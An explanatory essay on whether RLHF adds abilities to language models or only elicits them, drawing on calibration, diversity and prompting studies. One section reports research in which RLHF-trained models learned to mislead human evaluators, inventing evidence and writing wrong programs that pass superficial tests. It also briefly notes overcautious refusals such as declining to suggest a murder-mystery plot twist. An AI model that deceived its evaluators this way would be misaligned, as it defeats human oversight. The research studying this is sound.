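RLHF raised GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model can tell facts from tempting falsehoods. The base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, while the RLHF model did much better. One question is whether you can teach an old dog new tricks. Ordinary text usually continues with the proverb, so a good text predictor may choose it even if its training text also contained the truth about old dogs. RLHF could therefore have changed only which answer the model gives by default. However, OpenAI also tried giving the base model worked examples, and these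 evidently didn't produce as large a gain. OpenAI didn't check whether the RLHF data contained any TruthfulQA questions.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from Anthropic, reported that the effect of RLHF depended on the size of the model. Small models did worse on a wide variety of tests after RLHF, a severe case of the alignment tax. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than before when the prompt contained no worked examples, and as well as before when it did. Worked examples had removed InstructGPT's advantage on film reviews in the same way, which again points to elicitation. Anthropic also applied RLHF on natural language to models it had already trained on code, and their scores on programming tests rose. It tentatively attributed this to better instruction following.

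### What each stage of training contributes

Developers have since added to the recipe that produced GPT-4. *Tülu 3* (2024) described a fully public version that applies three methods in order. The first is SFT. The second, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model on comparisons of answers, as RLHF does, but without a separate reward model. The third is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether the model's answer is correct.

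Some developers also release a copy of the model after every training stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses three such models, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5. The order of the stages isn't fixed, since Apertus 1.5 has a round of reinforcement learning before DPO. The order affects how much improvement is attributed to each stage, because an early stage may produce gains that a later one would otherwise have produced.

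Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, allows the cleanest comparison because several of its models share one 7-billion-parameter base. The Think model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the Instruct model answers directly (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Both went through SFT, DPO and RLVR, while the RL-Zero models had only RLVR. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested these models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

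| Model | Training after the base model | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | none | 56% | 94–97% |
| RL-Zero | RLVR | 50–61% | 94–97% |
| Instruct | SFT, DPO, RLVR | 80% | 94–97% |
| Think | SFT, DPO, RLVR | 93% | 94–97% |

SFT accounts for nearly all of Think's gain on a single attempt. The model scored 92% after SFT, and DPO and RLVR together added about one more point. While OpenAI's SFT used 13,000 prompts and human demonstrations, the Allen Institute trained Think on about 2.3 million reasoning traces generated by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. If any stage taught Think new mathematics, it was probably SFT.

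Yet with 16 attempts the base model did about as well as the others. Even if Think solved every problem that the base model missed in 16 attempts, that would be at most about 6% of the problems. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the models differ in reliability and that the base model already had the underlying capability.

The extra attempts can help even a user who has no answer key. When Karouzos and colleagues scored only the most common of the 16 answers, the base model's score rose by 24 points to about 80%, the same as Instruct's score on one attempt. Think's score rose by only 0.4 points, because its 16 answers were nearly always the same.

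These figures may not generalise far, for two reasons. First, GSM8K is easy by current standards, and on a harder test the base model might produce no correct answers to select from. Second, Ettinger and colleagues included instructions and reasoning traces in the last part of the Olmo 3 base model's pretraining, to prepare it for the later stages. The base model had therefore already learned some of what GPT-3 had to learn in post-training.

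IFEval tests instruction following with requirements that a program can verify, such as a length limit. Think scored 79% and the RL-Zero models 49%, so RLVR alone didn't improve the base model nearly as much as the full recipe did. On HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, Karouzos and colleagues report 88% for Think and 81% for Instruct. With 16 attempts, Instruct led 98% to 96%.

Factual recall probably changed least. GPT-4's average score on the exams hardly changed after RLHF. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Think scored 96% on MATH, a set of competition problems, up from 49% for the previous generation's Olmo 2 Instruct. But its score on PopQA, which tests knowledge of less famous people and things, was 31%, down from 37%. Because the two models have different bases, this comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training on recall, but it does show that a huge gain in mathematics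 can come without a gain in factual knowledge.

### Which gains belong to preference training

An experiment on Llama 3 8B isolates the effect of preference training better than the Olmo figures. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) gives the model's scores after SFT and after reinforcement learning with PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT. The model took each test in two ways, answering immediately or writing out its reasoning first.

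| Test | How the model answered | After SFT | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | immediately | 12.2% | 11.0% |
| GSM8K | after reasoning | 54.8% | 73.9% |
| SciQ (science questions) | immediately | 87.3% | 91.1% |
| SciQ | after reasoning | 85.6% | 87.9% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | immediately | 71.8% | 76.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | after reasoning | 71.0% | 73.6% |

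The 19-point gain in mathematics is far too large to be chance, and it came from preference training, because SFT had already finished. So preference training does more than make answers more pleasant. But the model improved only when it wrote out its working, not when it had to answer immediately.

This suggests that PPO changed how the model writes out solutions. An SFT model may skip steps or stop too soon even when asked to reason, and people tend to prefer complete working, so a reward model would favour it. Karouzos and colleagues found something similar in the Think model. When they stopped it from writing out its reasoning, its scores fell by 18 points on GSM8K and 32 on HumanEval.

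Whether the 19 points count as an added ability depends on how many problems the SFT model could have solved with more attempts, which the scores don't measure. The Olmo 3 base model had almost the same score on one attempt and solved nearly every problem within 16. If the Llama model was similar, PPO mostly made correct solutions more common. The gains on the science and everyday questions were smaller, and a second model, Mistral 7B, gained less than a point on each of the three tests when it answered immediately.

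Ettinger and colleagues claim more for preference training, reporting that their DPO data "expands the reasoning frontier" of Olmo 3 Think beyond what SFT alone achieved, and that scores rose at every stage. The claim may well be true if "frontier" means the score on a single attempt. To show that DPO added an ability in the sense used here, they would need to give the SFT model many attempts at the problems that only the DPO model solves. GSM8K can't settle the question because the model had almost no room left to improve on it after SFT.

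This kind of preference training also differs from RLHF as OpenAI practised it. For example, GPT models judged some of the comparisons for Olmo 3 Instruct. If another model writes or judges the answers, it may pass on skills that no human contractor supplied, so a gain from DPO today is not necessarily evidence of what human feedback did in 2022.

### Confidence, and declining when unsure

GPT-4 was less well calibrated after RLHF than before it. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are correct. OpenAI found that on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, the base model was highly calibrated and the finished model was significantly worse.

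The training objectives probably explain part of this. Pretraining rewards a model for giving each continuation the probability with which it occurs. If option A is correct in 60% of questions of a certain kind and option B in the other 40%, the best prediction gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. But if the model gets one point for each correct answer, always choosing A scores 0.6 points per question on average, while choosing A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time scores 0.52. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the model to put all its probability on A, although the KL penalty counteracts this.

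A prompt can recover at least some of the information about confidence that an RLHF model no longer shows in its choice of tokens. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that when GPT-4 and ChatGPT were asked to write down the probability that their answers were correct, those probabilities were much better calibrated than the probabilities with which the models produced the answers. The comparison doesn't include base models, so we don't know whether prompting recovers everything the base model had.

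Declining to answer when unsure may be an ability that RLHF adds, since text on the internet rarely shows writers admitting ignorance. To decline well, a model needs a signal that separates questions it would get right from those it would get wrong, and it must act on that signal. GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, so it evidently had such a signal for them, and it could certainly write "I don't know." Training would then only have to teach it to write that when the signal indicated a likely error, and a few worked examples in a prompt might do the same.

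The Llama 3 experiment suggests that training does not necessarily make this connection. After SFT, the model's average calibration error on GSM8K was 44 points when it reasoned first. The error fell to 26 points after PPO, but a 19-point rise in accuracy accounts for the whole improvement. The figures are consistent with average confidence of about 98% before PPO and more than 99% afterwards.

A better test of the signal is how often the model is more confident in a correct answer than in a wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. On GSM8K that figure was 51% after SFT and 52% after PPO, so PPO did almost nothing to help the model tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* also tests versions of PPO with a reward adjusted for confidence. One of them reduced the calibration error on CommonsenseQA from 17 points to 5, but the chance of ranking a correct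 answer above a wrong one stayed at 58%. The model had become less confident in general. A model that is right 77% of the time can be perfectly calibrated by reporting 77% confidence in every answer, but identical scores can't help it decide which questions to decline.

### The loss of variety

Post-trained models also vary their answers less when asked the same question repeatedly. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested models on tasks that require unpredictability. When asked for a random number, the post-trained models tended to choose 7. In games such as rock-paper-scissors, they became almost fully predictable in some game states, which an opponent can exploit. Their creative writing was pleasant but less original. Models that scored better on common tests tended to do worse on these tasks.

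*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) found that RLHF made answers less varied, both for the same prompt and across different prompts. A 2025 study by Jiang and colleagues found that models from many developers gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests.

Karouzos and colleagues tracked how much variety Olmo 3's answers lost at each stage of training. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. In the Think model, SFT removed 62% of the base model's variety, DPO removed another 4%, and RLVR restored 4%. In the Instruct model, SFT removed 38%, DPO 23% and RLVR 5%. The two models ended up with similar variety, 38% and 34% of the base model's, while the RL-Zero models kept 93%.

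Preference training therefore causes only part of the loss of variety, and how much it removes depends on how much SFT has left. Think had learned to imitate just two other models, so its answers had already become similar before DPO. Instruct had learned from a wider range of sources and had more variety to lose. The result also depends on how variety is measured. In fiction, Think used a much more varied vocabulary than the base model, but its stories were more similar in meaning. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* likewise distinguishes variety in the next token from variety in whole answers, and finds that SFT and reward-based training affect them differently.

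Some of the lost variety did no harm, because a model that makes fewer mistakes also makes fewer different mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues measured the variety among correct answers separately on six tasks with checkable answers. When they excluded wrong answers, less than 10% of the decline remained on HumanEval, about 60% in mathematics and 83% on IFEval. So the trained models did lose some good alternatives, though the share varied greatly between tasks.

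Training may have erased the alternatives a model no longer gives, but if a prompt can bring them back, training only hid them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose such a prompt in *Verbalized Sampling*. They attribute the loss of variety to the people who compare answers, who tend to favour familiar text. If two jokes are equally good but the more familiar one wins slightly more often, the reward model will give familiarity a small bonus, and reinforcement learning can amplify that bonus until the model tells the same joke every time. Their prompt asks the model for several answers with a probability for each. It requires no training, and they report that it produces varied answers where a direct request keeps producing the same one.

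Asking for a long list of answers seems to work about as well as verbalized sampling, so the probabilities may not be why the method works. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the two on questions that have a known set of valid answers. When Llama 8B could give up to 100 answers, the plain request covered 92% of the set and a version with probabilities covered 94%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 93% and 87%.

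Either way, the trained models could still produce many of the answers they no longer gave by default. This counts against the conclusion of Karouzos and colleagues that lost variety can't be restored without changing the training. They tested only one method that left the training unchanged, which was to stop the model from reasoning before it answered. That didn't restore the variety, but they didn't try asking for several answers at once.

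A list doesn't recover everything, though. In rock-paper-scissors, a model has to make one unpredictable move each round, and being able to list all three moves doesn't help. For tasks like this, training has damaged the model's ability to sample at random, even if it can still produce every option. A list of valid answers to a factual question is also much easier to recover than the range of stories a base model might have written. Showing that the trained model can still produce that range would require comparing the variety of its recovered stories with the base model's.

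### Writing better than the contractors

RLHF could in principle make a model write better than the people who trained it. A contractor only needs to recognise the better of two stories, which is easier than writing either. The model can then learn to write more like the best of its own attempts, even if these are better than every demonstration in the training set.

This would be an advantage of preferences over demonstrations, but it doesn't show that RLHF added the ability. A base model has learned from professional novelists as well as from people who write badly, so its best stories may have been better than the contractors' even before RLHF. A better test would compare the RLHF model's stories with the base model's best attempts rather than with the contractors' stories.

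In Olmo 3's results, a judge model comparing single stories preferred those by Think and Instruct to the base model's more than 97% of the time, and RL-Zero's only about half the time. Suppose the base model wins 3% of the time and has the same chance on every prompt. Then there is a 95% chance that at least one of 100 base-model stories would beat a given story by the trained model. The true figure is probably lower, since some of those wins will be the judge's errors and others may come from a few easy prompts. Comparing many base-model stories with each trained-model story would be easy to run, and without that experiment we can't tell from a 97% win rate whether training created better writing or made it common.

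SFT makes the results even harder to interpret, because the Olmo models had learned from text by other, often stronger models. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, is related to some of the models that supplied Instruct's training examples, so it may have favoured a style it shares with them.

### Wrong answers that convince people

Perhaps the most worrying ability that RLHF may have added is convincing people of wrong answers. If people can't tell whether an answer is correct, RLHF rewards answers that seem correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes models more convincing when they are wrong.

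The question-answering part used passages of about 5,000 tokens, each with a question and two possible answers. A 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 chose an answer and argued for it. Wen and colleagues trained it with PPO, using one of two reward models. One was built from human judgements of arguments on this task, and the other from the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. They then hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to decide within three minutes which answer was correct, and paid them more for being right.

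For the programming part, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote solutions to competition problems. There weren't enough human judgements to train a reward model, so the reward was whether the program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This reward isn't literally human feedback, but Wen and colleagues chose it because people in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, and the results agreed with human judgements almost as well as people agreed with each other. Ten students with Python experience then had ten minutes to judge each program.

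| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate, after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted, after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

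The models' real accuracy hardly changed. In the first column, the evaluators did worse than chance after RLHF, so the arguments steered them towards the wrong answer. The last two rows cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the difference can't come from a change in which questions it failed.

Wen and colleagues checked several other explanations. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators made more errors after RLHF, depending on the setup, so a few gullible people can't account for the result. Evaluators also spent as much time on the model's answers after RLHF as before. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on true correctness instead, it became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the flaw was in the reward.

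After RLHF, the question-answering model invented more plausible-looking evidence and stopped arguing for both answers in the same paragraph. Wrong programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that people look for. In one example, a program written after RLHF passed all the tests its evaluator wrote, but only 27% of the full set. The program from before RLHF passed 58% of the full set, though it failed the evaluator's first test.

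RLHF clearly made the models more likely to mislead people on a single attempt, but it probably didn't add the ability to mislead. Before RLHF, people already accepted 30% to 47% of the models' wrong answers. If the chance of accepting a wrong answer were the same for every question, three wrong answers would have included at least one convincing one 65% to 85% of the time. But some questions may have been much harder to mislead people about, and programs that beat the evaluators' tests might have been very rare before RLHF. We could find out by sampling, say, 50 answers from the earlier model and showing the same evaluators the one with the highest reward, but Wen and colleagues didn't do this.

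### How much of the preference gain is length and style?

On Wen and colleagues' tasks, almost none of the increase in approval came from more correct answers. That is probably an extreme case, because the tasks were hard for models of that size and the evaluators had little time. In the Llama 3 experiment, by contrast, PPO led to many more correct math solutions. How much of a preference gain comes only from presentation must depend on how well the judges can check the answers.

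Length is the easiest aspect of presentation to measure. Wen and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Singhal and colleagues, who trained a model on a reward learned from votes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The model produced longer answers of lower quality. Developers now try to prevent this. Ettinger and colleagues adjusted the length of answers in Olmo 3's preference data to encourage short answers. They also report scores from a length-corrected version of AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge model compares answers to everyday requests.

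Even with this correction, a high preference score is weak evidence of ability on hard problems. On that version of AlpacaEval, Qwen 2.5 32B scored 82 and Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scored 69. But on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, Qwen scored 13% and Olmo scored 78%.

Style is harder to remove from the comparison, because users sometimes ask for a particular style. If someone wants the moon landing explained to a six-year-old, short sentences and familiar words are part of a correct answer, so a test that ignored style would miss a real improvement.

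## How much can prompting get from a base model?

People may prefer a trained model's answer even if the base model could have written it. The simplest way to find out whether it could is to leave the base model's parameters alone and change only its prompt. If it then does the task, RLHF can't have been necessary for the ability. This is probably the best argument that RLHF elicits abilities and doesn't add them, but its strength depends on what the prompt contained. If the model fails, it may still have the ability, because the prompt may just be bad.

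### From a bare question to an answer

A base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, in an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists other ways base models respond to a bare question, such as repeating it or adding background to it.

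Lin and colleagues wrote a prompt called URIAL to prevent this. It begins by introducing a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant, with queries under one heading and answers under another. A few sentences then describe the assistant as helpful, respectful and honest, and three sample exchanges follow. In the first, someone asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant declines and suggests talking to someone or going to the police. In the second, it explains how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and in the third it lists types of renewable energy. We can then put the question about France under a new query heading and finish with an empty answer heading.

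The model will now probably greet the user, as all three sample answers do, and then name Paris. It is still only predicting how the text continues, but the text now looks like a document in which answers follow questions. A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly examples can have this effect. Suppose the bare question is 50 times more likely to come from a list of questions than from a page that answers it, and each sample exchange is 20 times more likely to appear on a page with answers than in a list of questions. Three exchanges multiply the odds by $20^3 = 8{,}000$, from 50 to 1 against an answer to 160 to 1 in favour. The model doesn't explicitly do this calculation, but training it to predict text rewards behaviour that resembles it.

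The prompt supplied the format and tone and made it clear that an answer should come next. It didn't mention France, so the model must have learned about Paris in pretraining.

### Anthropic's fourteen conversations

Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested a prompt of this kind in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), about a year before ChatGPT came out. The prompt contained 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in all, with an assistant who is always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote the conversations without much care, before creating any of the tests. The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

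The prompt made the models better at picking the more helpful, honest or harmless response in about 200 pairs that the researchers wrote. It also made their text less toxic. Without it, larger models produced more toxic text than smaller ones. Askell and colleagues also gave Python tests to versions of the models with extra training on code. On these tests, the prompt lowered the scores of the small models and raised those of the two largest.

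None of the 14 conversations in the prompt showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour. They can't have learned this from the prompt's examples. More likely, they had learned from ordinary text how a polite and helpful character tends to behave, and the prompt led them to continue as that character.

Askell and colleagues also asked contractors to compare models in conversation, but left out unprompted models, which would rarely have kept to the dialogue format. So these comparisons don't measure how much people gained from the prompt. A prompt with just one conversation seemed to do worse than the full prompt.

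They then trained the effect of the prompt into the model, a method they called context distillation. The training minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X\mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big),$$

where $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is text from a large collection, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the model in training. The new model learns to predict text without the prompt as the original did with it. This is different from fine-tuning on the prompt itself. If the prompt is the list of numbers from 1 to 63, the original model expects 64 next, and so does a distilled copy. A model fine-tuned on the list learns that such lists are common, but has no reason to begin its next text with 64.

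Contractors preferred the prompted model to its distilled copy only about 53% of the time. Training had therefore turned a text predictor into an assistant almost as good as the prompted one, using only the original model's response to a prompt. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) points out that context distillation can, in theory, at best match the prompted original. So a model's default behaviour can change greatly without the model gaining any new ability. RLHF doesn't have the same limit, because a reward model can give higher scores to answers that no one has found a prompt for.

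Askell and colleagues expected prompting to have limits too. They wanted the model to be honest about its abilities, but a prompted model imitates honest-sounding people and may imply that it can book a flight. Someone could write in the prompt that it can't, but they would have to know every such limit in advance. Feedback on what the model does could correct mistakes that no one had predicted.

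### Comparing the models token by token

Lin and colleagues examined how post-training affects individual tokens. They compared Llama 2 7B with Llama-2-chat, the version that Meta had trained with SFT and RLHF. Llama-2-chat first answered a question, always choosing its most likely token. At each position in that answer, Lin and colleagues then gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token that Llama-2-chat had chosen.

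Over 1,000 test instructions, the base model ranked the tuned model's token first at 77.7% of positions, and among its top three at 92.2%. Two other pairs of models gave similar results, although their developers had used only SFT. The tokens that the base models ranked low mostly expressed style or caution, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and "cannot". The models usually agreed on the tokens that carried facts. In one answer, the base model's first choices included the word "Chihuahua" and details of the dog's weight and length. Given the opening words "Thank you for asking! The", it could write the answer fluently by itself.

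This is good evidence that the facts in these answers came from pretraining. But the 77.7% overstates how similar the models are. When the base model predicts the tenth token, it has already seen the first nine tokens of Llama-2-chat's answer, which act as a prompt. Lin and colleagues found that the models differed most at the start of an answer, as we would expect if the opening did much to guide the base model's later predictions. Many tokens are also easy for any decent model to predict, such as the second half of a long word. It would help to know how often a much weaker base model agrees with Llama-2-chat.

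The few tokens that differ can also matter a lot. At 7.8%, a 300-token answer has about 23 of them. Changing "can" to "cannot" alters one token and reverses the meaning, and one wrong step can ruin a long calculation.

### How URIAL compared with post-trained models

Lin and colleagues next tested the URIAL prompt on whole answers. On a scale of 1 to 5, GPT-4 graded answers to 800 ordinary instructions for helpfulness, clarity, accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded answers to 200 harmful or provocative instructions for safety. The table gives the average of the six grades. The "simple template" only marks where the instruction ends and the answer begins.

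| Base model | With a simple template | With URIAL | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With a prompt of 1,011 tokens, two of the three base models scored higher than their developers' post-trained versions. GPT-4 scored about 4.8. Safety partly explains the low scores in the first column, but the pattern is similar for helpfulness alone, where Llama 2 7B scored 3.05 with the template and 4.22 with URIAL, and Llama-2-chat scored 4.10.

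Post-training had somewhat damaged the models in the last column. The Mistral base model correctly answered that Facebook had changed its corporate name, but the post-trained one answered that it hadn't. The 70B Llama-2-chat refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery. Beating these models with a prompt therefore doesn't show that prompting can do everything that good post-training can.

The graders, which were OpenAI models, may also have favoured URIAL's style. Lin and colleagues had noticed that people like the way ChatGPT and GPT-4 lay out their answers, and they wrote their sample answers similarly, with a friendly opening, a numbered list where it suited the question and a closing summary. Human judges agreed with the graders' preferences 87.8% of the time, but this doesn't rule out a bias towards style, because people can like the same style. Lin and colleagues thought that coding,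 mathematics and tasks in which a model acts as an agent might still need training.

### Newer models and follow-up questions

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on more models in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, using MT-Bench. In each MT-Bench conversation, the model answers a question and a follow-up, and a judge model scores its answers out of 10.

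| Base model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, post-trained | Second answer, URIAL | Second answer, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Base models prompted with URIAL beat their post-trained versions on the first answer only for Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 2 70B, both of which Lin and colleagues had also tested. They lost on the second answer in every case. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the post-trained 70B model gained 1.6 points on the first answer, while the base model with URIAL gained only 0.1. Either post-training had begun to add something that prompting couldn't elicit, or the same prompt elicited less of what a better base model could do.

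The second answers suggest that the prompt was at least partly to blame. GPT-4's base model scored 5.04 on them, lower than the much weaker Mistral 7B. GPT-4 is unlikely to have learned less about conversation from pretraining than Mistral did. URIAL's sample conversations all end after one answer, so they don't show the model how to handle a follow-up.

With better prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, Zhao and colleagues closed about two-thirds of the gap on first answers and more than half of the gap on second answers. Adding follow-ups to the three sample conversations raised the second-answer score from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding three new two-part conversations to the unchanged originals raised it to 6.71. To improve the first answers, they tried 100 candidates for a fourth example and kept the best, then chose a fifth and a sixth from the candidates that had scored well. These three examples raised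 the first-answer score from 6.95 to 7.81.

The gain on first answers is probably somewhat inflated, because Zhao and colleagues chose the examples by their MT-Bench scores. On AlpacaEval, which they didn't use to choose examples, the same examples raised the base model's win rate only from 7.3% to 8.2%. Adding randomly chosen examples stopped helping after 10 to 30. No prompt they found matched the post-trained model, but they didn't search very widely, and they acknowledged that a search with more computing power might find better examples.

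They also tested the base model of Mistral 7B v0.2 with no examples, always choosing the most likely token and penalizing repetition. It scored 6.6 on first answers, against 7.0 with URIAL and about 8.1 for the post-trained version. When they sampled more randomly, the base model's score fell much further than the post-trained model's. Post-training therefore seems to remove some of the unlikely tokens that can make an answer go wrong. This makes the model more reliable, but a user can get part of the same benefit by changing the sampling settings.

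### What a prompt can teach

A prompt could teach a model something new. Suppose we invent a card game and explain the rules in a prompt, and the base model can then play it. Pretraining gave the model the ability to learn rules from a description, but it can play this game only because we explained it. So a successful prompt shows that the model already had an ability only if the prompt leaves out what the task is meant to test.

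Zhao and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B scored 7.81 on first answers with six correctly matched examples and 6.25 with none. When they moved each sample answer to the next question, so that every answer was a good reply to the wrong question, the score fell to 2.13, where 1 is the minimum. The model apparently continued the pattern and gave answers that didn't fit. When they deleted the sample questions and kept only the answers, it scored 6.98, better than with no examples. So the model learns from the prompt, mostly what an answer should look like and how it should relate to the question.

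In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured how much outside information a model needs to reach a given score. They looked for the shortest computer program that reaches that score with access to the model's parameters. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or new parameters. They used the model itself to compress any text in the program, so text the model could easily have predicted takes up almost no space.

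A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, to 72.2%. Without help, none of the three base models tested scored above 29.6%. The shortest programs were mostly prompts, and in those the Python code alone takes 3,704 bits. If this program was one of them, its prompt contained only about 650 bits that the model couldn't have predicted. That is too little information to teach arithmetic, so nearly all of the skill must already have been in the parameters.

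In a second experiment, however, programs of 100,000 bits still left base models well below their best scores. The Olmo 3 7B base model needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K, and programs that long contain training examples or new parameters, not prompts. The post-trained model gained almost nothing from programs longer than 10,000 bits, but its post-training had included GSM8K training questions. These figures are upper limits, since shorter programs may work as well.

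A failed prompt is weaker evidence than a successful one for the same reason. Lin and colleagues also gave Llama 2 7B ordinary examples with short, plain answers, and its average grade was 3.18. The same model averaged 4.33 with URIAL. A researcher who had tried only the plain examples might have concluded that post-training accounted for most of the difference between the base and post-trained models. The GPT-3 prompt that InstructGPT beat could have been just as far from the best one, since it was chosen in a contest between two people who each spent only an hour with the model.

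The person writing the prompt may also know things that no one knew before RLHF. Lin and colleagues could copy the style of ChatGPT, which didn't exist when people were prompting GPT-3 in 2020. This affects how easily anyone could have found the ability in the base model, not whether the model had it. Anthropic's 14 conversations avoid the problem because two people wrote them before ChatGPT existed.

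### One character among many

Some people draw a broader conclusion from the success of prompts. On the forum LessWrong, rpglover64 (2023) asked in *What's actually going on in the "mind" of the model* how InstructGPT had acquired the new capability of following instructions. Jozdien replied that the capability wasn't new. On Jozdien's view, GPT-3 can imitate any of the many characters and processes that produce text, including some that follow instructions, and a prompt indicates which one to imitate. Jozdien argued that fine-tuning makes the instruction-following characters much more likely to appear even without a prompt, but that InstructGPT is still imitating a character.

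rpglover64 objected that this was still a qualitative difference, because the two models give very different outputs for the same input, even if a simple change to the prompt would make them similar. Jozdien partly agreed, and explained that the claim was about the range of text the model can imitate, not what it does by default.

The two sides mostly disagree about how much prompting to allow, since a good prompt removes much of the difference seen with a plain request. One useful test is to take an output from the fine-tuned model and look for a prompt that makes the base model produce the same output. URIAL is a looser version of this test because it aims for answers of the same quality, not the same wording.

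The character view also explains why Anthropic's prompted models avoided harm without seeing an example, and why models give less varied answers after post-training. Jozdien expected that matching stronger fine-tuning would take more information in the prompt, which is consistent with URIAL falling behind newer post-trained models.

But the view doesn't settle whether RLHF adds capability. A model can imitate a brilliant mathematician only as well as its own mathematics allows. If training improved that mathematics, we could still describe the result as a character, even though GPT-3 couldn't have played that character before. The view is testable only if it includes the claim that some practical prompt would have made the base model perform as well. That claim looks about right for everyday questions, but the prompting experiments support it much less for difficult mathematics or long tasks.

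### Why newer base models are a poor test

A base model from 2026 often differs from GPT-3 in the kind of text it was trained on. GPT-3's developers trained it before any ChatGPT conversations were on the internet, while more recent web text includes many of them, as well as articles and answers that models wrote. Developers also add instructions on purpose, as the Allen Institute did in the last part of Olmo 3's pretraining.

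Some pretraining data is written as instructions and answers or as dialogue. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes a way to turn web documents into pairs of instructions and answers, which produced pretraining sets of about 23 billion and 300 billion tokens. By comparison, the roughly 13,000 demonstrations for InstructGPT totaled only about 550,000 tokens. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) describes very small models pretrained entirely on chat-style dialogues. If a base model trained on such data answers a bare question, that doesn't show whether ordinary text would have taught it to.

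Prompting results are also harder to interpret when a base model's training text includes answers written by post-trained models. If RLHF gave one model a new ability, and the next base model trained on that model's answers, a prompt could bring out the ability with no further RLHF. Pretraining would then appear to have supplied an ability that originally came from RLHF.

Not every new base model acts like an assistant. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) says that its French-led multilingual model was released in instruction-tuned versions because base models haven't learned basic skills such as answering questions. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) shows the base version of Ministral 3 3B, from December 2025, continuing an instruction as if it were ordinary text. But these examples only show what the models do by default. A model may have seen many instructions in pretraining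 and still need prompting to follow one.

No one seems to have measured well yet how much instruction data in pretraining improves the results of prompting. Researchers could do so by training two base models that differ only in that data and giving both the same prompts. *FineInstructions* already includes suitable models with 1.8 billion parameters, trained either on the original documents or on the same number of tokens of instructions and answers made from them.

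The Olmo 3 result on GSM8K is less affected by this problem than most. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used a copy of the model from the end of the first stage of pretraining, before the Allen Institute added the instructions and reasoning traces. The large gain from a very short program therefore can't depend on that data, though the model was trained on recent web text.

The older experiments are better evidence of what RLHF did to GPT-3. Anthropic trained its 2021 models mostly on web pages and books, with some Python code, and a prompt still turned them into usable assistants. GPT-3 itself improved a great deal with the prefix from OpenAI's contest. Neither experiment used a prompt as good as URIAL, so both probably underestimate what those base models could do.

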